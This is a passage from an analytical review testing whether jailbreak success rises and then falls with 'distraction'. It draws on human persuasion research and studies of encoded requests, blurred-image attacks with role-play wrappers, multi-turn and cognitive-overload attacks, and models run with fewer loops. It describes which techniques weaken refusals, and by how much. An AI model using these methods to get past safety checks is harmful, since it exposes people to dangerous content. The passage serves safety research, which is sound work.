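I don't think pressure to please an experimenter explains the best of the earlier evidence. Like effort justification, it should raise agreement with strong messages as well as weak ones, which is not what Petty, Wells and Brock found. Romer's criticism of the usual measure of counterarguing is harder to answer. If that measure is only a by-product of attitude, then many studies that appear to show distraction interrupting counterarguing show only that distracted people sometimes disagree less.

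### Two opposed effects in studies of multitasking

Research on people who use several media at once has returned to the question. In *Does Multitasking Increase or Decrease Persuasion?*, Jeong and Hwang (2012) compared people who gave a message their full attention with two multitasking groups, one that treated the message as the main task and one that treated it as secondary. Multitasking made people understand less of the message, think they had understood less, and counterargue less.

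Both of McGuire's factors therefore seem to change in the expected directions, but this does not show which change affects attitudes more. Jeong and Hwang argued that weaker counterarguing would increase persuasion, but did not test whether it does.

In *The Underlying Mechanisms of Multiscreening Effects*, Segijn, Voorveld and Smit (2016) tested this with 182 students in a laboratory furnished as a living room. Some watched television while using a programme guide on a tablet. The others used the two devices one after the other, or used only one. An advertisement for SodaStream, a brand few of the students knew, appeared in the commercial break, in a banner on the tablet, or in both, depending on which devices the student used.

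Students who used both screens at once were much worse at recognising the brand afterwards. An estimated 24% of them could pick it out of a list, compared with 57% of the others. They also took about 13 seconds to identify the logo as it emerged from visual noise, compared with about 11 in the other groups. When asked for reasons not to buy the product, they gave an average of 1.22, compared with averages of 1.40 to 1.91 in the other groups.

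Segijn and colleagues then used mediation analysis to estimate how much each of these changes contributed to students' attitudes towards the brand. In the analysis of counterarguing alone, using two screens was associated with 0.58 fewer counterarguments, and each counterargument was associated with an attitude 0.25 points lower on a seven-point scale. The method multiplies these two numbers, which gives a gain of about 0.14 points. The table shows the estimates when recognition and counterarguing are analysed together.

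| Path from using two screens to brand attitude | Estimated effect, in points | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Through poorer recognition | −0.24 | −0.48 to −0.07 |
| Through fewer counterarguments | +0.14 | +0.02 to +0.33 |
| Remaining direct effect | −0.10 | −0.64 to +0.44 |

This is the best evidence that distraction can push the same attitude in both directions at once. Recognition and counterarguing were almost uncorrelated, so they don't appear to measure the same thing. Segijn and colleagues note that recognition appeared to have the larger effect, but the intervals are wide enough that counterarguing could easily have the larger one.

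These estimates deserve only limited weight. The opposed effects appeared together for only one of the four outcomes. For willingness to buy the product and attitude towards the television advertisement, only the counterarguing path was distinguishable from zero, and for attitude towards the banner, only the recognition path was. The students also listed their counterarguments after rating the brand, so those who had just rated it poorly had a reason to come up with objections. Randomly assigning people to use two screens does not solve this, because the number of counterarguments was not randomly assigned.

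Recognition is also a poor measure of reception in McGuire's sense. Segijn and colleagues suggest that people mistake the ease of recognising something for liking it, which is a different process from failing to be persuaded by an argument because they didn't understand it. Familiarity alone can help a soft-drink brand, but it probably can't do the same for a case for comprehensive examinations. The experiment also only compared using two screens with not doing so, so it couldn't show whether persuasion rises and then falls as distraction increases.

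Segijn and colleagues also say that a second task can interfere with the first either by using up a general supply of attention or by needing the same sense. They report Jeong and Hwang's finding that people counterargued less when both media were visual than when one was visual and the other was audio. Some of what looks like a shortage of general capacity may therefore be competition for one particular resource. Overload explanations of jailbreaks refer to general capacity, so they would need revising if the same were true of models.

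### What happens to persuasion on average

Jeong and Hwang later combined the results of 49 studies in *Media Multitasking Effects on Cognitive vs. Attitudinal Outcomes* (2016). On average, people who were multitasking took in less but were persuaded more, as measured by attitudes and other outcomes, so persuasion was still rising with distraction in these studies. The cognitive losses were greater when the tasks were unrelated, when they were physically further apart, and when people had less control over the media. If comprehension matters to persuasion, persuasion should start to fall soonest under those conditions.

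*A Meta-Analysis into Multiscreening and Advertising Effectiveness* (2019) covers only the use of a second screen while watching television. It reports the same kind of cognitive loss but no overall effect on how people felt about the advertising. The narrower scope may explain part of the difference, because two screens compete for visual attention, whereas multitasking in general includes activities such as reading with the radio on, which may leave more of the message intact.

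An average of zero could mean that weaker resistance and poorer memory cancel each other out. The 2019 analysis gives this some support, because it identifies attention and resistance as two of three processes through which multiscreening affects memory and persuasion. The third, enjoyment, explained none of the effect in Segijn and colleagues' experiment. But pooling studies from both sides of a peak in persuasion, or pooling weak messages with strong ones, would also produce an average of zero. Buller's 38 earlier studies tended towards reduced persuasion, while the 49 multitasking studies tended towards increased persuasion. Neither average can establish an inverted U, because the studies differ in their distractions, messages and audiences and so cannot be placed on a single curve.

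The inverted U in human persuasion is therefore mostly an inference. There is good evidence that distraction reduces comprehension. It probably also reduces counterarguing, but the evidence for this is weaker because it relies heavily on what people write down afterwards. Combining the two effects in McGuire's formula produces a peak only if their sizes are right, and nobody has measured those sizes across a wide enough range of distraction to check. Rosenblatt's experiment is the only direct sign of both a rise and a fall with one message, and half of its falling side is missing.

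If jailbreak success rises and then falls as distraction increases, the match with human persuasion would not confirm a shared cause, because the human curve is itself uncertain. Nobody has traced the whole human curve, partly because each extra level of distraction normally requires a new group of people who haven't already heard the speech. Researchers can give a language model the same request at dozens of levels of difficulty, with no memory of the earlier attempts carried over.

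## Experiments in which jailbreak success rises and then falls

Huang and colleagues ran this kind of sweep with harmful requests written in code. Each code replaced some letters of the alphabet with other letters or numbers, and replacing more letters made it harder to follow. With no letters replaced, the request was plain English. The codes were random, so a model had to learn each one from the prompt instead of recalling it from training.

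In tests across the full range of difficulty on two small models from 2024, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, jailbreak success was highest when the code replaced a moderate number of letters. It fell to zero at the hardest settings.

With easy codes, the models often gave stock refusals and rarely produced incoherent or empty replies. As the codes got harder, refusals dropped to zero and were replaced by incoherent or empty replies. The distraction hypothesis requires the replies to change in this order.

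Huang and colleagues detected refusals by checking whether an answer opened with a stock phrase, so they would have labeled a refusal as incoherent if the model garbled it while writing in code. Some failures at the harder settings may therefore be refusals. The evidence for the rise in success is more reliable, because refusals were already declining at settings where many answers were still coherent enough to count as successes.

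Franco found near-zero success rates for fixed disguises, so these results are now mostly outdated as a measure of risk. Franco's rates do not cover codes invented for each attempt.

### Comparing models of different ability

A code that defeats one model may be easy for another, so the number of replaced letters is a poor scale for comparing models. Huang and colleagues therefore gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in the same codes. Scores fell steadily as the codes got harder, so a model's score is a rough measure of how much of its ordinary ability it kept. They then plotted attack success against the MMLU score $m$ and fitted a quadratic curve for each model:

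$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR}}=\beta_0+\beta_1 m+\beta_2 m^2.$$

If $\beta_2$ is negative, the curve is a hump that peaks at $m=-\beta_1/(2\beta_2)$. For the Claude, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 models, jailbreak success first rose and then fell as the codes got harder and scores dropped from their plain-text level.

For Google's Gemini models, the attack succeeded less often as the codes got harder, with no initial rise. Huang and colleagues don't explain this result. Perhaps the Gemini models refused so few lightly encoded requests that harder codes could do little to reduce refusals further. Or perhaps even the easiest codes tested were already hard enough to suppress refusals.

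### Harmful requests in blurred images

Song and colleagues ran a larger and more informative test. They turned 770 harmful requests into images of text at nine resolutions, from 15 to 300 dots per inch (DPI), and asked each model to answer the question in the image. Load is lightest at 300 DPI, where the text is sharp, and heaviest at 15 DPI, where it is unreadable. They also asked the models to transcribe the images, to measure separately how well the models could read them.

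They divide the range of resolutions into three zones. In the "blind zone", at 30 DPI and below, models are safe because they cannot read the request. In the "attack comfort zone", from 45 to 150 DPI, models can mostly read the text but often comply. From 200 DPI upwards, models read almost perfectly and refuse again. The table gives the full results for three models.

| Resolution (DPI) | Claude Sonnet 4.5: characters read correctly | Claude Sonnet 4.5: attack success | GPT-4.1: attack success | GLM-4.5V: attack success |
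| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 99.4% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 58.3% |
| 200 | 99.3% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 63.3% |
| 150 | 99.3% | 0.1% | 4.9% | 65.8% |
| 120 | 97.1% | 11.4% | 12.1% | 66.2% |
| 90 | 94.5% | 36.1% | 12.7% | 66.7% |
| 60 | 92.0% | 42.9% | 32.5% | 43.3% |
| 45 | 92.3% | 30.1% | 31.7% | 15.8% |
| 30 | 53.6% | 0.3% | 31.8% | 0.0% |
| 15 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Plain text, no image | – | 0.0% | 12.7% | 29.2% |

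Claude Sonnet 4.5's results form the clearest inverted U in either study. As resolution fell from 150 to 60 DPI, its reading accuracy dropped by about seven points, while attack success rose from almost zero to 42.9%. This resembles the results at low and medium distraction in Petty, Wells and Brock's experiment, where people remembered nearly as much of the weak message but resisted it less.

The zones fit other models less well. GPT-4.1 complied with 31.8% of requests at 30 DPI, inside the supposed blind zone, and its compliance barely changed from 30 to 60 DPI. For GLM-4.5V, jailbreak success doubled from 29.2% with plain text to 58.3% with the sharpest image, and blurring added only another eight percentage points. Load doesn't easily explain the first increase, since a model that can read almost every character of a sharp image doesn't seem to be under heavy load.

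### How much of the rise legibility can explain

Song and colleagues' reading scores make it possible to roughly separate the two factors in $c(1-s)$, which are recovering the request ($c$) and getting past the safety check ($1-s$). Dividing attack success by reading accuracy gives an estimate of $1-s$, how often the model complied with requests it could read. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 at its peak attack success, this is $0.429/0.920$, or about 47%. The same model complied with none of the requests in plain text.

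| Model | Plain text | Sharpest image | Peak success | Characters read at peak | Estimated compliance with legible requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.9% | 92.0% | 47% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.0% | 0.0% | 40.8% | 94.5% | 43% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.7% | 2.1% | 32.5% | 84.9% | 38% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 17.3% | 4.7% | 47.1% | 77.7% | 61% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.4% | 35.1% | 67.4% | 92.4% | 73% |
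| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5% | 48.1% | 57.5% | 99.5% | 58% |
| Intern-S1 | 90.8% | 90.0% | 95.0% | 99.7% | 95% |

(The reading scores come from the full results for each model. For a few models, Song and colleagues' summary table gives different figures.)

The main conclusion holds even if the reading scores are badly wrong. A model can't recover more than 100% of the requests, so its compliance rate on the requests it recovered is at least as high as its overall success rate. If the judges scored the answers correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with at least 42.9% of the requests it understood at 60 DPI, and the safety check had clearly become less effective.

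Character accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model recovered the request, though. An average of 92% could mean that the model read every image with a few errors, or that it read most images perfectly and a few not at all. A wrong letter also matters more in the name of a chemical, where it might make the request unrecoverable, than in "the". Each image contained a long role-play story around the request, so most of the characters scored belonged to the story. The models also transcribed the images as a separate task, and may have read them more accurately then than while answering.

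PaddleOCR, an ordinary text-recognition program, read only 67.7% of the characters at the resolutions where attacks worked best, which is another sign that the models were partly guessing. Language models can fill in an unreadable word from its context, which helps transcription but may also help them recover a request from very little text.

The estimate becomes unreliable at resolutions where jailbreak success falls. At 30 DPI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read 53.6% of characters and complied with 0.3% of requests. Dividing the second figure by the first puts its compliance with legible requests at 0.6%, which would suggest that it had resumed refusing. More likely, it couldn't recover the request from half the characters. For GPT-4.1, the same calculation at 30 DPI gives 46%, which is higher than at the resolution where its jailbreak success peaked. The calculation can show that the safety check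 weakened between sharp and moderately blurred images, but not what happened to the check when the images were blurrier still.

A model may also understand a request, not refuse it, and still give a useless answer. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Why Does Weak-OOD Help?*, include this possibility in an exact decomposition ("weak-OOD" is their term for inputs mildly unlike those in a model's training data). In the notation used here, with $s$ now the probability that the model refuses a request it has understood, it is

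$$A=c\,(1-s)\,q,$$

where $A$ is attack success and $q$ is the probability that a request the model has understood and not refused gets a harmful, relevant answer. The equation follows from the definitions, because a successful attack needs all three. It doesn't assume that the factors are independent, or say why any of them changes.

Zhou and colleagues also measured refusals directly while making text in images progressively more irregular. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model. The last column below is 100% minus the other two.

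| Strength of the distortion | Refused | Attack succeeded | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest | 58.5% | 42.5% | about 0% |
| Low | 50.9% | 50.2% | about 0% |
| Middle | 36.1% | 56.8% | 7% |
| High | 17.5% | 12.7% | 70% |
| Extreme | 6.1% | 10.8% | 83% |

(In the first two rows, refusals and successes add up to slightly more than 100%, so either some answers counted as both or the two figures came from separate runs.)

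Refusals fell with each increase in attack strength, even after the attack stopped working. The attack therefore failed at high strength because the answers were useless, rather than because the model refused, as it had at low strength.

The first three rows are the better evidence that the safety check weakened. Refusals fell by 22 percentage points across them, while a score for how well the model understood the request's intent barely changed, from 0.250 to 0.253. That score then dropped to 0.231 at high strength. When a model can't tell what it is being asked, refusals would fall even if the check worked perfectly, so the last two refusal figures don't show that the check kept weakening. Success fell from 57% at the "middle" setting to 13% at "high", and the sweep has no setting in between, so the true peak could lie anywhere around there.

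GPT-5 showed a weaker version of the same pattern when Zhou and colleagues scrambled images to different degrees. It refused 97.7% of requests with intact images, 91.1% with mild scrambling and 85.2% with the strongest scrambling. The average harmfulness score of its answers rose from 1.45 to 2.24 and then fell to 1.73. One of the comprehension measures is hard to believe, because GPT-5 correctly classified only 5.6% of the intact requests as harmful or harmless, yet refused nearly all of them. That classification therefore doesn't measure the recognition of harm that leads to refusal.

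Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues helps explain why attack success doesn't rise before it falls on some models. They scrambled images for several versions of LLaVA, an open model. A version with extra safety training never complied with the intact requests, and the attack's success rate on it peaked at an intermediate level of scrambling. The standard versions already complied with many intact requests, so scrambling mostly lowered the success rate. Intern-S1 complied with 90.8% of Song and colleagues' requests as plain text, and its rate barely rose. The standard LLaVA versions and Intern-S1 had little resistance to remove, which would limit the rise whatever its cause.

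### Whether the peaks could be artefacts

Song and colleagues chose each model's "comfort zone" peak after seeing all nine results. The highest of several noisy measurements is usually too high, because a setting is more likely to be chosen when chance raises its score. With 770 requests, a success rate near 43% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, so chance can't explain a measured rate of 42.9% if the true rate is zero. It could easily explain the "peak" for Intern-S1, which scored 94.6% at 120 DPI, 95.0% at 150 and 92.5% at 200. A better method would choose the resolution using half the requests and measure success on the other half.

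Choosing the best setting is a bigger problem for Huang and colleagues, whose sweeps used only 35 requests. With that sample, the margin of error for a success rate of 50% is about 17 points. If ten settings all had a true rate of 50% and their errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 63% on average by luck alone. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites a general warning that small evaluations produce wide intervals and unreliable comparisons, which applies to these sweeps. Huang and colleagues did retest their chosen settings on 320 requests, where success ranged from 59% to 86% across five models. This confirms that moderately hard codes worked very well. But they did not retest the easy and hard ends on the larger set, so the retest provides little evidence about the exact shape of the curve.

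In the 35-request sweeps, each request also got six attempts, each with a new random code, and counted as a success if any attempt worked. Repetition can raise different points on the curve by different amounts. Suppose single attempts succeed 10% of the time at each of two settings. At the first, a tenth of the requests always succeed and the others never do, so six attempts still give 10%. At the second, every request has a 10% chance on each attempt, so six independent attempts give $1-0.9^6$, or about 47%. Chouldechova and colleagues found something like this with Llama 2. The average success rate of single attempts stayed near 20% at most settings, but the rate for the best of 49 attempts rose as they made the model's answers more random.

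This could exaggerate the rise in Huang and colleagues' curve. With no letters replaced, all six attempts would use the same prompt and probably get similar answers, because Huang and colleagues ran the models at the setting that makes answers most predictable. Codes that replace more letters differ more from one another, so some of the increase in success may come from trying a more varied set of prompts. The fall in refusals is better evidence for the rise, since trying more varied codes shouldn't by itself make a model refuse less often.

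The fitted parabolas add less evidence of a rise and fall than they seem to. A parabola always has a turning point, so fitting one can produce a peak that isn't in the data. For example, if success rates were 0%, 60%, 80% and 80% at four evenly spaced MMLU scores, they would never fall, but the best-fitting parabola would rise to 85% between the last two points and drop to 79% at the last. To test for an inverted U, a researcher should check separately that success rises before some point and falls after it. For Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, the plot of success against the number of replaced letters shows both the rise and the fall without any fitted curve. Claims about the other models, and about exactly where each peak lies, depend more on the parabolas.

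Errors by the judge could distort either the rise or the fall. In Nguyen, Menon and colleagues' *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), translating requests into languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a judge that only checked for refusal phrases. The rate was 2.7% with a judge that also scored whether the answer was specific and convincing. For one model, 31 of 50 answers that the researchers reviewed only translated the request back into English. A judge that only checks for refusal phrases would hide the fall altogether, because it counts confused answers as successes.

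Huang and colleagues' human checks protect against this. The checks lowered the measured success rate on the 320 requests from 82.2% to 64.1% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 89.6% to 86.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Song and colleagues used three language models as judges and had people review the answers on which the models disagreed. The three models agreed on 95.9% of answers, and people who reviewed 200 of those unanimous verdicts agreed with all of them.

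However, those judges applied a loose standard. They were told to count an answer as unsafe if it showed a compliant attitude towards an obviously harmful request, even if it contained no useful instructions. They were also asked only about the answer, so a model could misread a blurred request, write something harmful on another subject and still be counted as a success. Agreement between judges doesn't fix either problem. The peaks may therefore somewhat overstate how often models gave usable harmful help, though they still show a large drop in refusals.

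A more serious limitation is that Song and colleagues put every request in the main experiment inside a role-play pretext that is itself a jailbreak. They then repeated part of the test without the pretext on two models.

| Model and wording | Plain text | Sharp image | Blurred image near the peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubao Seed 1.6, request alone | 0.0% | 3.5% | 9.2% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6, with role-play | 17.3% | 5.2% | 47.1% |
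| Qwen3-VL, request alone | 0.0% | 3.1% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-VL, with role-play | 31.4% | 35.1% | 67.4% |

Without the wrapper, blurring raised success by only six to nine percentage points, compared with 32 to 42 points with the wrapper. Song and colleagues reasonably conclude that the wrapper amplifies an existing weakness, but the large peaks came from combining blurring with role-play. A blurred image might make the model worse at noticing that the role-play is a pretext. The interrupted process would then be closer to suspicion about a speaker's motives than to recognising a harmful topic. Song and colleagues report only one blurred setting without the wrapper, so their experiment can't show whether success also rises and then falls for bare requests.

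### Other attacks and ordinary conversations

Inverted Us appear with more than one kind of image. Zhou and colleagues varied the strength of three existing image attacks against GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Doubao 1.6. Attacks with mild distortion typically succeeded more often than those with no distortion or the strongest distortion. The peaks fell in different places, as expected, because the attacks measure strength in different units. Song and colleagues found that requests in Chinese, too, succeeded more often near the peak than at 300 DPI, by 21 percentage points for GPT-4.1, for example.

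The type of difficulty seems to matter a lot. In another of Song and colleagues' experiments, blurring images raised Qwen3-VL's jailbreak success rate from 8.1% to 64.9%, while added noise, covered patches and other distortions raised it only to between 11.8% and 17.8%. If only load mattered, equally hard images should have about the same effect whatever the distortion. Song and colleagues did not match the distortions for difficulty, so the result doesn't rule out that explanation, but blur does look unusual.

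*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that encoding and other forms of obfuscation still sometimes worked on all seven models it covers, including one that resisted most other attacks. It did not vary the amount of obfuscation, so its results don't show whether success rises and then falls as obfuscation increases.

Jailbreak success can also rise and fall for reasons that have little to do with load. *Deceptive Delight*, a study by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested a conversational attack that mixes a harmful topic with harmless ones. Across 8,000 attempts on eight unnamed models, the attack's average success rate was 64.6%, compared with 5.8% for asking directly. Success was usually highest at the third turn and lower at the fourth.

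The number of turns is a poor measure of distraction, even though the curve has the expected shape and Unit 42 explains the attack in terms of a limited "attention span". The third turn asked for more detail about the harmful topic, which could raise the score simply by drawing out more harmful material. Unit 42 suggests that success then fell because enough harmful text had built up to trigger the safety mechanisms. Under the distraction hypothesis, success should instead fall because the model stops following the request. The number of harmless topics would be a better measure of distraction, and adding more of them didn't necessarily improve the results.

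Researchers chose the difficulty in all these experiments. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) instead examines what people do on their own, using 2.2 million real conversations with chatbots. Some came from the general public, and others from hacking competitions and a site where people shared their strangest chats. The study counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if a classifier rated both the user's and the model's messages as toxic, and as a failed one if only the user's messages were toxic.

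Creo and colleagues then compared about 104,000 of the conversations on twelve measures, including length, variety of vocabulary, predictability and an estimate of the demand on working memory. Jailbreaks were barely more complex than ordinary conversations. The largest difference was in length, with an effect size of 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1. This means that a randomly chosen successful jailbreak would have longer user messages than a randomly chosen ordinary conversation about 60% of the time. Successful jailbreaks also used a slightly less varied vocabulary. Successful and failed jailbreaks differed at most negligibly on every measure.

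If heavy load were a common reason for real jailbreaks to succeed, successes and failures should differ in some way, but these data could easily miss the difference. A classifier wouldn't flag an encoded request as toxic, so the study would have classed most conversations like those in Huang and colleagues' experiment as ordinary. It might have classed a politely worded request for weapon instructions the same way. The comparison also tests for a general shift towards higher or lower complexity, so it could miss a pattern in which attacks work best at middling complexity and fail at both extremes. Successes and failures could then have the same typical complexity, and the effect size would be close to zero.

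## Whether a demanding task takes capacity away from the safety check

Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still read most of a blurred request at 60 DPI, but it often complied with requests it had refused when the text was sharp. According to the overload hypothesis, this happens because tasks compete for the model's limited capacity. In Huang and colleagues' account of coded requests, translating into and out of the code competes with working out an answer and classifying the request as safe or unsafe.

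Their main evidence is the fall in MMLU scores as the codes got harder. But a model could do badly on MMLU and fail to refuse for separate reasons, whereas the hypothesis requires the tasks to compete for a limited capacity.

### What could run out in a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each one through the same stack of layers. It writes each token with one pass through the stack, called a forward pass, which uses the same number of layers whether the token is easy or hard to predict.

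Human working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about, is more flexible than a transformer's fixed set of layers. Someone who finds a speech easy to follow has attention left over for objections. A transformer uses all its layers even on an easy request, so an easy request doesn't free any for the safety check. If a hard request takes capacity away from that check, it must do so through some limit more specific than the number of layers.

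The most obvious limit is depth. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so a model can't recognise a request as harmful until earlier layers have decoded its content. Suppose a model has 40 layers and needs 5 to process clear text but 25 to decipher a blurred image. That leaves 35 layers for everything else when the request is clear text, but only 15 when it is a blurred image.

Attention could also run short. In each layer, several attention heads gather information from other tokens, and each head gives token $i$ a weight

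$$a_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

where $s_i$ is a score for how relevant the token is. The weights sum to one, so a head can attend more to one token only by attending less to others. If a safety instruction has $e^{s}=4$ and 16 other tokens have $e^{s}=1$ each, the instruction gets 20% of the weight. Add 80 more such tokens and it gets 4%. But if the instruction has $e^{s}=1000$, its share falls only from 98% to 91%. So attention does limit a head, but training can teach the head to keep hold of what matters. Different heads also have separate budgets.

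The last possibility is interference between features. Models represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap, and strong activity in one can distort the reading of another. This should make models refuse some harmless requests as well as answer some harmful ones.

A model can get around the limits of a single forward pass by writing, because each token it writes brings another pass that can use the text so far.

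*StructBreak* (2026) looked for competition in the attention weights of Qwen2.5-VL-7B by giving it harmful requests in complicated visual layouts. It reports that the layouts drew attention away from the model's safety constraints, and interprets this as a sign of overload. But attention weights must sum to one, so some of that loss would occur with any large addition to the prompt. The drop also doesn't show that the model would have refused if attention to the constraints had not fallen.

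Researchers also disagree about what overload should look like. *StructBreak* treats attention that spreads out as a sign of heavy demand. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) compared safe and unsafe answers to questions about several images. It suggests that overloaded models concentrate their attention too much on solving the task, though its evidence is a correlation. If both spreading and concentrating count as overload, attention patterns can't do much to test the hypothesis.

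### Reducing the computation directly

A better test is to give a model less computation and see whether it stops refusing before it stops being useful. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, did this with an unusual kind of transformer that runs the same block of layers several times. If $h_k$ is the model's internal state after $k$ loops and $x$ is the input, then

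$$h_{k+1}=f(h_k,x).$$

The operator can choose the number of loops when running the model, without changing its weights. The table shows results for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, a small model trained with four loops.

| Loops | Harmful requests it helped with | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Maths problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 3.8% | 87.3% | 4.6% | 77.5% |
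| 3 | 5.4% | 85.7% | 7.2% | 79.2% |
| 2 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 6.2% | 69.2% |
| 1 | 62.2% | 30.6% | 17.3% | 30.8% |

With half its usual computation, the model kept 89% of its accuracy in maths but helped with harmful requests more than five times as often. The distraction hypothesis needs a range like this. At one loop, the model also refused more harmless requests, so its responses to harmful and harmless requests became more alike, much as distracted listeners treated good and bad arguments more alike. (The one-loop figures are less reliable, because Azizi and colleagues discarded incoherent answers and only 98 of the 260 answers to harmful requests remained.)

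The model could still detect harmful requests, but it didn't refuse them as it should have. A simple classifier could use the model's internal state to tell harmful requests from harmless ones almost as well after one loop as after four. In a related model at full depth, removing one direction of internal activity associated with refusing cut refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 13%.

This is the best evidence that a shortage of computation can disable refusals first, but it supports overload less strongly than it appears to, because Azizi and colleagues largely prevented the problem by changing the training. When they gave a second model, Huginn, safety training at randomly chosen depths, it complied with at most 4.0% of harmful requests at every depth from 1 to 32 loops. With standard safety training, the figure reached as high as 19.4%. So the model had enough computation to refuse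 even at shallow depths, and the standard version had apparently never learned to refuse there.

The experiment also removed computation manually. A blurred image leaves every layer of an ordinary model in place, and no one has yet shown that deciphering the image uses up those layers' capacity.

### Whether a second task costs a model anything

If tasks compete inside a model, adding a harmless second task should make the model worse at a harmless first one. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy on reasoning questions generally fell when the model had to do another task at the same time. Longer prompts can't be the whole explanation, because scrambling the order of the statements in a problem, which adds no length, also lowered accuracy.

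*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) found that models working on a task sometimes failed to follow a formatting instruction, and that adding the instruction lowered their MMLU scores by 6% to 10%. A formatting instruction is a reasonable stand-in for a safety rule, since the model has to follow it while doing something else. The reasoning model o4-mini solved 93% of single maths problems without a formatting rule but only 27% of problems in chains of three with one. Because the number of problems changed as well, this drop can't be attributed to the rule alone.

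Irrelevant material can impair performance even when it adds no extra task. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) compared sentence comprehension alone, with added noise and with a second task. People relied more on plausibility when they had a second task. They were 6.4 percentage points more accurate on plausible sentences than on implausible ones, compared with 3.5 points with noise and 2.5 points with neither. GPT-4o showed a similar shift for most types of sentence. But many other models did no worse with the second task than with noise, so having to perform it seems to have done no additional harm.

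Adapala (2025), in *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models*, tried to separate the effect of irrelevant text from the effect of length. Mixing unrelated passages into a question lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy from 85% to 72%, while neutral padding of the same length lowered it to 82%. Since the padding was irrelevant too, it isn't clear why the passages lowered accuracy more. Three of the five models scored zero even on the plain questions, so their results can't be used to measure the effect of load.

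A second task can evidently interfere with a model's reading, reasoning and formatting. Refusal might be more robust than these abilities, because training has strongly reinforced it, or more fragile, as it was in Ouro.

### Attacks designed to overload the model

*Cognitive Overload Attack* (Upadhayay, Behzadan and Karbasi, 2024) based an early version of the hypothesis on cognitive load theory, which comes from research on teaching. The theory distinguishes intrinsic load, which is the difficulty of the material itself, extraneous load, which comes from irrelevant information or poor presentation, and germane load, which is the effort that helps the learner understand. Researchers can measure load in people by giving them a second task and seeing how much worse they do at it as the first gets harder.

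Upadhayay and colleagues adapted this method by making models complete one or more load tasks before answering a question. Answers to harmless questions got worse as the number of load tasks increased. When the researchers asked for programs that draw an owl or a unicorn, the drawings became less recognisable, and eventually some models stopped producing working code.

They then substituted harmful questions and raised the load step by step until a judge model classed the answer as unsafe. Across six models, the attack eventually succeeded on 75% to 100% of 232 questions. Their graph plots a running total of successes against load. It rises steadily, but a running total cannot fall, and each new level also gave the attacker another attempt. Claude 3 Opus gave unsafe answers to 213 of the 232 questions at the lightest load.

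On another set of 100 questions, GPT-4 gave no unsafe answers at the two lightest levels and 42 at the third. This result is more suggestive because extra attempts alone probably wouldn't produce such a sudden change.

The experiment by Upadhayay and colleagues can't isolate the effect of load, because they disguised every harmful question. Most of the load tasks also made the model rework the disguised question or its own answer, so a heavier load changed how the model handled the harmful text. Besides overload, the researchers suggest that safety training doesn't generalise well to such prompts. They also acknowledge that the results varied considerably with the choice of judge.

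Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that studied coded requests, reported a larger effect in *Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models*. They tested two DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models on 520 harmful requests, using short prompts with a single goal (low load) and long prompts with several parts and redundant context (high load). The refusal rate fell from 21.54% under low load to 4.04% under high load in the 14-billion-parameter model, and from 29.23% to 0.58% in the 32-billion-parameter model.

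Those reductions are too large to be noise, but the high-load prompts differed in several ways. A long prompt puts more text between the harmful request and the answer, and extra context can make a request look legitimate. When a prompt has several parts, a model can answer the harmless ones and skip the rest without saying so. Huang, Zhan and colleagues detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "sorry", so they wouldn't have counted this as a refusal.

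The low-load refusal rates are also suspiciously low for plain harmful requests. The same four percentages appear in the ablation, in which Huang, Zhan and colleagues removed parts of their full attack. There, the refusal rates are 4.04% and 0.58% under the full attack, which combines load with first-person wording and a structured template, and 21.54% and 29.23% under the same attack without the load. So the experiment apparently measured what load adds after two other techniques have removed most refusals. It doesn't show whether load would make a model comply with a plain request that it would normally refuse.

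### When harm becomes detectable inside the model

Song and colleagues looked inside a model for the delay that a shortage of layers would predict. They used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. For each layer $l$, they took the internal state $h^{(l)}$ at the last token and computed

$$p^{(l)}=\sigma\big(W^{(l)}h^{(l)}+b^{(l)}\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

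where $p^{(l)}$ is the estimated probability that the input is harmful. They fitted the weights $W^{(l)}$ and $b^{(l)}$ on 120 harmful and 120 harmless texts, holding back a fifth for testing. Then they froze the probes and applied them to images.

The probes classified sharp images of harmful requests as harmful in the early layers. When the images were blurred within the range where attacks worked best, the internal states in the early layers resembled those for harmless inputs, and became clearly distinct only in deeper layers. Song and colleagues conclude that deciphering the blurred images used up the early layers' capacity, so the requests got past the safety mechanisms there.

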